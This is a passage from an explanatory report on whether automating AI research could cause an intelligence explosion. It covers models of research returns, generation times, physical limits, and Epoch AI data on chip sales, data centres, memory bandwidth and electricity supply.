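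The paper also lists training compute as a possible bottleneck. Algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which the paper treats as conclusive evidence that ability does not depend simply on the product of software efficiency and training compute. In its extreme example, ability equals training compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, software efficiency or training compute. If training compute is 100, raising software efficiency from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times more able, but any further increase has no effect until the company adds compute. The paper also suggests a more hopeful reading, that companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones, and might otherwise have found different algorithms.

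Cunningham and colleagues see a clear interaction for inference compute, since even a very capable AI researcher needs chips to run on. They have almost no data on how much AI companies spend on this. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, though probably from a low base.

They think filtering pretraining text is probably a one-time gain. Data for later stages of training may be easier to expand, though, and AI could help design the environments in which models practise tasks.

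Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a dispute over whether a lack of data will slow progress toward superintelligence. Tom Davidson expects AI to find a learning method that needs far less data and works in many fields. He cites people as proof that such a method is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary knowledge is in experts' heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, he thinks it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and the first attempt to use it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments, says that a shortage of experts already limits his work. Reed's argument supports a delay of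 years more than a permanent stop, and Davidson's example of human learning is not evidence of how long AI would take to find an equally good method.

The last group of problems concerns skills that do not transfer. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely that AI will improve some parts of model training more than others, causing temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute. If AI reduced the compute for one stage to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Similarly, code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can at most double in speed on that hardware.

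They likewise think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow skills, such as coding and mathematics, than across all skills, because computers can check answers in those fields. Narrow progress might still spread to other skills if, for instance, an AI system working only on benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that learns from very few examples.

### Limits on parallel work

More inputs would not remove every delay. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) notes that the usual research equation lets a technology advance at any speed, given enough researchers. The exponent λ lowers the benefit of each extra researcher but doesn't cap the speed of progress. Yet no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because the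 work takes several rounds of changes and tests.

Trammell therefore limits research effort to whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work. A good simulator of the factory would be one such technology, since it would let engineers test many changes at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another.

If this technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the earlier conditions for an explosion still hold. If it lags behind the workforce but improves faster than the technology under study, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Economists have barely studied which of these is realistic. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research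 problem for a fixed time, to find the team size at which additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

AI systems doing research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records. But identical copies share blind spots. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

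Some steps in an experiment also have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but finishing any one of them sooner requires faster chips or better methods.

### When growth reaches infinity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out what such waiting does to the mathematics. He begins without it, using the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where A is some measure of AI ability and f is any positive function. When the ability is A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

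t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth has a finite-time singularity if this integral is finite. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so the singularity comes after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential and the integral is infinite.

The equation dA/dt = A·log A lies between these two cases. The percentage growth rate of A is log A, which keeps rising, so the growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A·log A) is log(log A), which grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. Starting from 10, A is about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

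The equation could describe AI researchers whose individual productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Ord considers this possible but fragile, because a little duplicated work would slow the growth and a second factor of log A would bring back the singularity.

### Generation time

The result changes if improvement comes in separate rounds. An AI system cannot contribute to its successor's successor until the successor exists. Suppose each round takes at least some fixed minimum time, whether a day or a second. Any period of years then contains a finite number of rounds, and each round adds a finite amount of ability. Ability is therefore finite on every date, however fast the gain per round increases.

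A singularity requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, so generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Halving the time each turn, as in Solomonoff's pattern, is fast enough, but turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly. Ord proves that fitting infinitely many turns into a finite time is also sufficient for a singularity as long as the gains add up without limit, which they can do even if they shrink from turn to turn.

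He compares two extreme processes to show that neither condition can make up for the other. In one, the nth turn takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity.

Whether a process has a singularity may matter little in practice, and the absence of one is no reassurance to anyone concerned with the next decade. If A starts at 1, the process without a singularity reaches a number of more than 600 digits in just over two years. The process with a singularity takes about 100 years to reach infinity, and after 50 years A is still rising by only about two units a year.

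Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on how the process behaves at every later level. A product of responses above 1, the threshold used by Cunningham and colleagues, is evidence for continued acceleration, but the responses may change. Ord suggests that AI companies also report their generation times.

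### Delays in the three loops

Generation times differ widely between improvement loops. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the program that organises its work, while Ord says developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same.

A minimum generation time would limit the acceleration in Solomonoff's pattern, in which the first doubling takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long. Suppose each turn of a loop brings exactly one doubling. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* put the time to train a leading model at about three months. With that as the minimum, the software loop's first four doublings would take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one would also take three months, which is 16-fold growth a year. If printing enough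 new chips always took a year, the chip technology loop would settle at one doubling a year. If building a chip factory always took two years, the chip production loop would never speed up.

After ten years, software would have improved by a factor of about 540 million and chips by a factor of 512, and there would be 32 times as many chips. These figures are illustrative, because AI could shorten each delay and each turn of a loop might bring more or less than a doubling. Still, they show how different delays could make loops with equally strong feedback behave very differently.

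Ord describes a plausible sequence on this basis. Progress is exponential while people do the research. It becomes super-exponential as AI shortens the generation time, then exponential again at a much higher rate once that time stops falling. Finally, it levels off as ability approaches a ceiling.

### Physical limits

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) AI can progress before it reaches effective physical limits. They describe their paper, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, as a rough research note.

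For software, they compare AI with the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. They assume that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, so matching the brain's efficiency would reduce training compute by five orders of magnitude. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's could save another 4 to 12, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. This is the least certain of their estimates, because it treats one operation in a computer as equal to one in a brain and adds a wide range for improvements nobody has made.

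Physics sets a firmer limit on the energy efficiency of chips. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one, and the surroundings must absorb the lost disorder as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this sets a minimum energy for each erasure. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which Davidson and colleagues round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times the 10¹³ that chips achieved at the time of their estimate.

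Current chip technology would reach its limit much earlier, after about a 200-fold improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

Energy sets the limit on chip production. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow AI to use 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all the sun's energy would multiply this by another billion.

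The table converts this headroom into years. The yearly rates are the round numbers from Genewein and colleagues given in the first section, along with the tenfold estimate of software progress. The rate for chips measures compute per dollar, and the rate for the number of chips measures spending, so both are only approximate guides to energy use.

| Source of growth | Room left | Growth per year | Years to the limit |
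|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³ times | 3 times | 27 |
| Software, faster estimate | 10¹³ times | 10 times | 13 |
| Chips, current technology | 200 times | 1.5 times | 13 |
| Chips, Landauer's limit | 3 million times | 1.5 times | 37 |
| Number of chips, energy on Earth | 300,000 times | 2.5 times | 14 |
| Number of chips, all solar energy | a further billion times | 2.5 times | 23 more |

Faster software progress would shorten these periods. If software improved threefold every tenth of a year instead of every year, 27 years would shrink to less than three.

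The room for improvement looks smaller when measured in jumps in ability rather than in orders of magnitude. If a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 continued to take 1,000 times more effective compute, software improvements alone would have room for about four more. Davidson and colleagues put the combined limit of all three loops at 24 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth and 33 with all of the sun's energy, which leaves room for 8 and 11 such jumps respectively. Progress could also stop earlier if, as Ord suggests, neural networks or the available training data have lower limits.

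Energy would become a constraint well before chip production reached its physical limit. If growth continued at 2.5 times a year, the first hundredfold increase would take five years, and AI chips would then use 10–30% of today's electricity supply. To keep up that pace, the world would have to expand its power supply almost as fast as its stock of chips.

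## How fast research returns have diminished in chips and software

Physical limits leave AI a great deal of room to improve, but how fast it could improve depends on how much harder research gets along the way. Economists estimate this by comparing past growth in research effort with the growth of the technology it produced. The four-sector growth model uses such comparisons to set β, which measures this increase in difficulty, at about 0.2 for chips, 1 for software and 3.1 for technology in general.

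### How economists estimate β

In Jones's equation, when research effort and technology have both grown at steady rates for a long time, the return to research, λ/β, equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of effort. With a return of 2, the technology doubles twice each time research effort doubles.

Dividing the growth rates gives only the ratio of λ to β, so economists who report β alone often set λ to 1. If λ were really 0.5, a β of 0.2 would become 0.1. The threshold for acceleration would stay the same, because it depends only on that ratio. But the gap between λ and β, which determines how quickly growth accelerates beyond the threshold, would shrink from 0.8 to 0.4.

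### Moore's law

From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

The data cover 1971 to 2014. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 4.2 by 21.5 gives a β of about 0.2. The inverse is the return: each doubling of research effort came with about 5 doublings of transistor counts. Yearly growth rates give the same result. With continuous compounding, research effort grew by 6.7% a year and transistor counts by 35%.

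Bloom and colleagues present this history as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, while in the growth models it is evidence that chip research has unusually high returns. Both conclusions are right. A researcher in 2014 added about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971, but transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before.

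Research returns have diminished much faster across the whole American economy, as measured by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examined the data, in which productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a β of 3.7, and the method Bloom's group used gives 3.1. At 3.1, each doubling of productivity needs almost nine times as much research effort as the one before.

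Erdil and colleagues doubt that the data can support this estimate. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 67 years of data are about as informative about λ and β separately as three independent observations. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the research effort in the data had no effect on productivity. The measure of effort is also crude, since it divides spending on intellectual property by the earnings of university-educated men. An error in the estimate would have a limited effect on the growth model, because general research contributes less to the explosion threshold than any other sector.

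β also depends on what one counts. If engineers measured progress by how narrow transistors are, instead of how many fit on a chip, halving the width would count as one doubling instead of two. The same history would then give a β of 0.4. Counting transistors suits the growth models better, because they assume that the number of AI workers rises in proportion to computing power. But the gap between 0.2 and 3.1 does not show that chip research is 15 times easier than research in general.

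### Does the figure hold for AI chips?

The growth models need a β for computing power per dollar, which is not the same as transistor count. Designers can get more computing power from the same number of transistors by arranging them better, and a chip with more transistors may cost more.

GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI, are a closer comparison. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson report the figures in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Between 2006 and 2022, the cost of computing power on GPUs halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research and development spending, which is again a β of 0.2. For computing hardware over a longer period, the cost halved about seven times per doubling.

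This reasonably supports the figure from transistor counts, but Eth and Davidson warn that both hardware estimates may be somewhat too high. The GPU data also end in 2022, the year Nvidia launched the H100, so they are little evidence about the chips AI companies have since spent most of their money on. It is also hard to decide whose research to include. Erdil and colleagues note that critics of the work on Moore's law found its results sensitive to reasonable changes in how research effort is measured.

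A return of 5 also includes gains from spending on equipment and materials, not only from researchers' thinking. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, so the return would fall to about 3 if AI replaced only the thinking. It then doubles this to 6 because better chips allow companies to train smarter AI as well as run more of it. It cuts the result to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and allows for a further reduction because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits.

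The correction for equipment is easier to defend than the doubling, which is not based on data. With a return of 3, AI would have to do a third of hardware research, instead of a fifth, to reach the explosion threshold through hardware alone. If it automated the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold would rise from about 13% to 18%. The growth model's thresholds would therefore stay low if β_H were moderately wrong, but not if a physical limit made returns fall steeply.

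### Returns to software research

The most detailed software data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers update frequently. Erdil and colleagues tracked it from 2013 to 2024. They converted its playing strength into software efficiency by treating about 99 extra Elo points as equal to a doubling of computing power. They measured research effort by the number of test runs completed each day, which reflects the amount of experimentation more than the number of researchers.

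Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 2.4, far above the threshold. But this method requires steady growth, and Stockfish improved unevenly, with a large jump in 2020 when it adopted a neural network. A statistical model that allows for jumps gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which means that doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31% faster, while doubling efficiency makes further progress about 28% slower. The resulting return is 0.83, about a third of the first estimate and slightly below the threshold.

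The estimate's standard error is 0.15, so a true value of 1 would not be surprising. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

The same paper had data only on the average rate of progress for four other fields, and it measured effort there by the number of people publishing on the subject. The table gives the returns, with the range for chess calculated from the standard error.

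| Field | Period | Return (λ/β) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic problems | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 |

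The threshold of 1 lies inside every range except the last. The rate of progress for SAT solvers is a rough inference. An earlier study concluded that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, and Erdil and colleagues derived a doubling every two years from this by assuming the pace of Moore's law. A β_S of about 1 is a fair summary of the table, but the data can't show whether software is above or below the threshold.

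Language models matter most, but they are not among these fields. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, which falls between estimates of eight months for training and about four months for the cost of running them. They start from the return of 1.4 for image recognition and argue that the return for AI software is higher, for two reasons. Methods that improve a model after its main training multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and software progress also gives AI new abilities, which measures of efficiency don't capture. Each might double the return. Their best guess is between 1 and 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stops growing.

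Only the starting figure comes from measurement, and the final range allows very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling of software after full automation takes one month. With a return of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so software improves eightfold in seven months and the next doubling takes another eight. With a return of 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With a return of 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and improvement in the model becomes infinite after about three and a half months.

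### Compute for experiments

Eth and Davidson lower their estimate because software researchers had more compute every year, which may explain some of their success. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time larger computers made a new scale of model possible. With a fixed stock of chips, there would be no new scales to explore.

The correction could be large. Suppose compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, σ is 1, and compute grew as fast as the number of researchers. With chips held fixed, only the researchers' third of the effort can grow, and the return for image recognition falls from 1.44 to about 0.5. If compute grew faster than the number of researchers, the return would be even lower.

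Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and abundant AI labour could choose experiments more carefully, check them for errors before they start, and stop them once the result is clear. Companies can also learn from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

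Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from company behaviour how well labour can replace compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that people did all the research in those years. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so companies should have shifted towards it more strongly the more easily one input can replace the other.

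One version of their model uses labour and compute as the inputs to research. It gives an estimate for σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes the two strong substitutes. The other version replaces compute with experiments about as large as the company's leading models, and gives an estimate of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

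The same data can give both answers. Suppose a company's staff stays the same size while compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the company uses 400 times as much compute for research. This very strong response to the lower price implies a σ of about 2.6. But if the company's leading model also takes 400 times as much compute to train, the company can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each costs 40 times as much relative to wages. The company did not replace any experiments with labour despite the higher price, which implies a σ of zero.

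If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research output. The software loop could then keep accelerating only if research got easier as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the estimates in the table become relevant again.

Neither version is convincing. If the first were correct, adding training compute should leave the estimate of σ unchanged, but the estimate falls sharply. A gap in the data affects the second version more. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

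Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The two figures may count different things. A different ratio would not affect σ if it stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu could not check whether it did. They also had to use total headcount because their data did not separate researchers from other staff, and they estimated some wages from job advertisements.

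The second version does expose a weakness in the proposed ways around the shortage. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the leading model more capable. If experiments have to keep up with that model, a company can run no more of them than before. Learning from models a thousand times smaller helps, but a fixed advantage changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. To remove the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will behave. The price data don't show whether AI researchers could do that.

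### The odds for each loop alone

Forethought uses this evidence to estimate the probability that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own once AI does all the work in it. Its rough estimates are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The analysis, which Forethought calls a rough research note, again leaves out regulation.

The 50% reflects a return close to the threshold of 1. Besides the range of 0.5 to 2, the note cites an estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The 65% rests on the adjusted return of about 4 for chip technology. That return is far above 1, but it justifies less confidence than it otherwise would because it comes from a time when chips were further from their limits.

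Forethought gives its highest probability, 80%, to the loop for which it offers no measured return. Its argument resembles Trammell and Korinek's account of machines that build more machines. Robots that could build and run chip factories by themselves would multiply exponentially, and any improvement in their design would make the growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The argument is plausible for robots with these abilities, but the 80% is conditional on someone managing to build them.

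The probabilities are also correlated. If they were independent, the chance that at least one of the two research loops could accelerate alone would be about 83%, or about 97% with chip production added. Forethought's figures for the combined loops are lower, at 75% and 90%, even though loops that are too weak alone could succeed together. Forethought expects the returns to rise or fall together, because all three loops would weaken if greater intelligence did little to help research. This makes both a very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than they would be if the probabilities were independent.

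## How fast AI hardware is growing and what could slow it

Forethought's 80% figure for the chip production loop depends on robots that nobody has built yet. The growth that companies have achieved with human workers is easier to measure, and it is the baseline AI would have to beat to count as having sped up hardware growth.

### Counting the world's AI chips

Most public figures on AI hardware come from Epoch AI. Information about chip sales is patchy, so it estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and press reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* names five suppliers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. To add different chips together, Epoch AI compares their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic and gives the total in H100-equivalents.

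The estimates are firmer for some suppliers than for others. In January 2026, Epoch AI put Nvidia's sales of its H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2023 at about 420,000, with a 90% range of 360,000 to 500,000. Epoch AI had no revenue model for Huawei and warned readers not to take its Huawei ranges too literally.

The researchers use satellite images and permits to study data centres. By September 2026, this work covered 86 sites that together held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

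The first three rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. The last two rows track the record for the largest single data centre, and their yearly rates were calculated from the doubling times.

| Measure | Since | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
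| Training compute of leading language models | 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Power of the largest data centre | mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Compute of the largest data centre | August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |

The first row describes new chips, not the total in use. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, and about 60% of all compute ever sold will be less than a year old.

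Sales grew much faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024. The slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that it had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in its quarter ending in July. Hardware is therefore growing exponentially, with no sign of super-exponential growth in these sales.

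The largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The record was 100,000 in September 2024. If it kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by then, so either the record will grow more slowly or another site will overtake Hyperion.

### Money and better chips

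Companies can buy more compute by spending more or by getting more for each dollar. Compute sold has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, so spending has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year (2.5 / 1.49). On a logarithmic scale, which suits rates that multiply, higher spending accounts for 56% of the growth in compute and better performance per dollar for 44%.

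The split is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 36% to 66% a year for growth in performance per dollar, and at the top of that range better chips would account for slightly more than half. But its spending figures support the central estimate. In constant dollars, companies spent about $22 billion on the chips it tracks in the first quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so spending grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

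Spending contributed even more to the growth of the largest systems in earlier years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months and hardware cost doubled every year, so higher spending explains about three quarters of the growth in performance.

The yearly averages hide large swings. Spending on chips roughly tripled in 2024, while performance per dollar rose only 23%. In 2025, spending rose by about 63% and performance per dollar by 91%, because buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That move is enough to explain the jump from 23% to 91%, so the jump doesn't show that an AI-driven acceleration had begun.

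Over a longer period, the pace looks steady. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016. That is also an improvement of about 49% a year, although the comparison covers only two chips.

Performance per dollar also depends on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase at the end of 2025, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' price, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's high margin. If competition reduced that margin, compute would become cheaper without any technical progress, but this could happen only once.

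These figures lower the earlier estimate of growth in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues assumed that spending rises 2.5 times a year, which is plausible for a fast-growing laboratory but too high for the whole industry. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, the industry's effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year instead of about tenfold, and a thousandfold increase takes about three and a half years.

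### Why training runs cannot keep outgrowing the chip supply

Training compute for leading models has grown five-fold a year, twice as fast as chip sales. At those rates, the largest training run's share of the world's compute doubles every year. If that share started at 1%, it would reach 100% in less than seven years. Companies can delay this by training for longer, but then each model arrives later.

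So far, the leading laboratories have been able to outgrow the supply because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, which include research, training and inference:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
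| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five laboratories used about 6.1 million in total. Suppliers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two, so the five laboratories used about 40% to 50% of the chips in operation. Other AI developers, and systems that choose advertisements and posts, probably used much of the rest.

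OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing power grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of that stock and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock keeps tripling. Their share would then double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, the two companies would need all of it in less than three and a half years.

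Once a few laboratories use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For their compute to keep quadrupling each year, total spending would then have to grow about 2.7-fold annually, even if chips kept improving at the recent rate. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI considers possible for 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029 and reach about $19 trillion in 2030, almost a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI started to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

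If the laboratories' spending stopped growing at that point while chips kept improving by 49% a year, growth in their compute would slow over several years. Because most of their stock of chips would be recent, the next year's purchases would still raise total compute by about 90%, and the following year's by about 70%. The gradual slowdown would leave AI some time to make up the difference with better software.

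The slowdown may also have started already without showing in the data. Epoch AI has little information on the training of closed models since early 2025, so the five-fold trend in training compute is less certain for recent models.

### Memory and the links between chips

An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. A model writes an answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. For each token, the chips read the model's weights (the numbers set in training) from memory.

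Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Writing answers of 1,000 tokens requires reading them 1,000 times, which takes about 870 milliseconds however many users share the rack. Each user also requires half a millisecond of additional memory traffic and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic.

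With ten users, the rack takes about 870 milliseconds to move data and only 15 to do arithmetic, so doubling its arithmetic speed would barely make it faster. Arithmetic becomes the limit only when about 870 people use the rack at once.

New chips do not improve evenly in these respects. Nvidia's GB300 rack does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than the GB200 and has 54% more memory, but it reads that memory at the same speed. The links between chips also matter because a large model is spread over many chips. When Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs, the racks reached about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed but only 30% of their theoretical memory speed. Delays in the links probably explain part of that gap.

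To account for all this, Li (2026) built an index that includes memory and communication between chips, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index and reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If inference limits the number of AI researchers a company can run, that number could have grown almost twice as fast as a count of H100-equivalents suggests.

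Epoch AI had earlier calculated a smaller difference. It found that memory speed across the world's chips was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year and arithmetic by 3.4, and concluded that capacity to run a fixed model was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year. The size of the correction therefore depends on the method and the type of work. Neither figure describes training or experiments, which use memory and arithmetic in different proportions, so inference capacity cannot replace compute in the growth models.

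Demand for compute is growing faster than supply under either estimate. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has risen about tenfold a year. These counts exaggerate the growth in demand because they include small models, which use less compute per token, but Epoch AI still thinks a shortage is likely. Research would then have to compete with paying customers for compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

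### Chip factories, packaging and memory supply

Making an AI chip takes several kinds of factory. One makes the processor, and others make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory close together so that data can move quickly between them. These parts are poor substitutes for one another (their elasticity of substitution is close to zero), so a surplus of processors is of little use without memory.

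Prices suggest that the whole supply chain is under strain. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, although older chips normally become cheaper. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in all of 2025. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as exceeding supply. However, rental prices don't show which part of the chain is scarcest.

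Individual suppliers can expand quickly. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in its second, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. But chip designers share manufacturers, so a jump in one company's shipments doesn't mean that total factory capacity grew as fast. Beyond a certain point, making more chips requires more factories, which take years to build.

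### Electricity and construction

Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). The property firm JLL forecasts that data-centre capacity will rise from 103 gigawatts to 200 by 2030. These totals include data centres that do no AI work. Excluding cooling and other equipment, the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts by January 2026, about twice New York City's average consumption.

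The finance scholar Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects far more construction. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), he estimates that the United States alone will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. By his conversion, that would power about 155 million average American households, more than the country has. His estimate is almost twice JLL's forecast increase for the entire world, and the two extra years it covers hardly explain the difference. One of the two forecasts is probably badly wrong. Which one is right matters more to the chip production loop than small differences in chip performance do.

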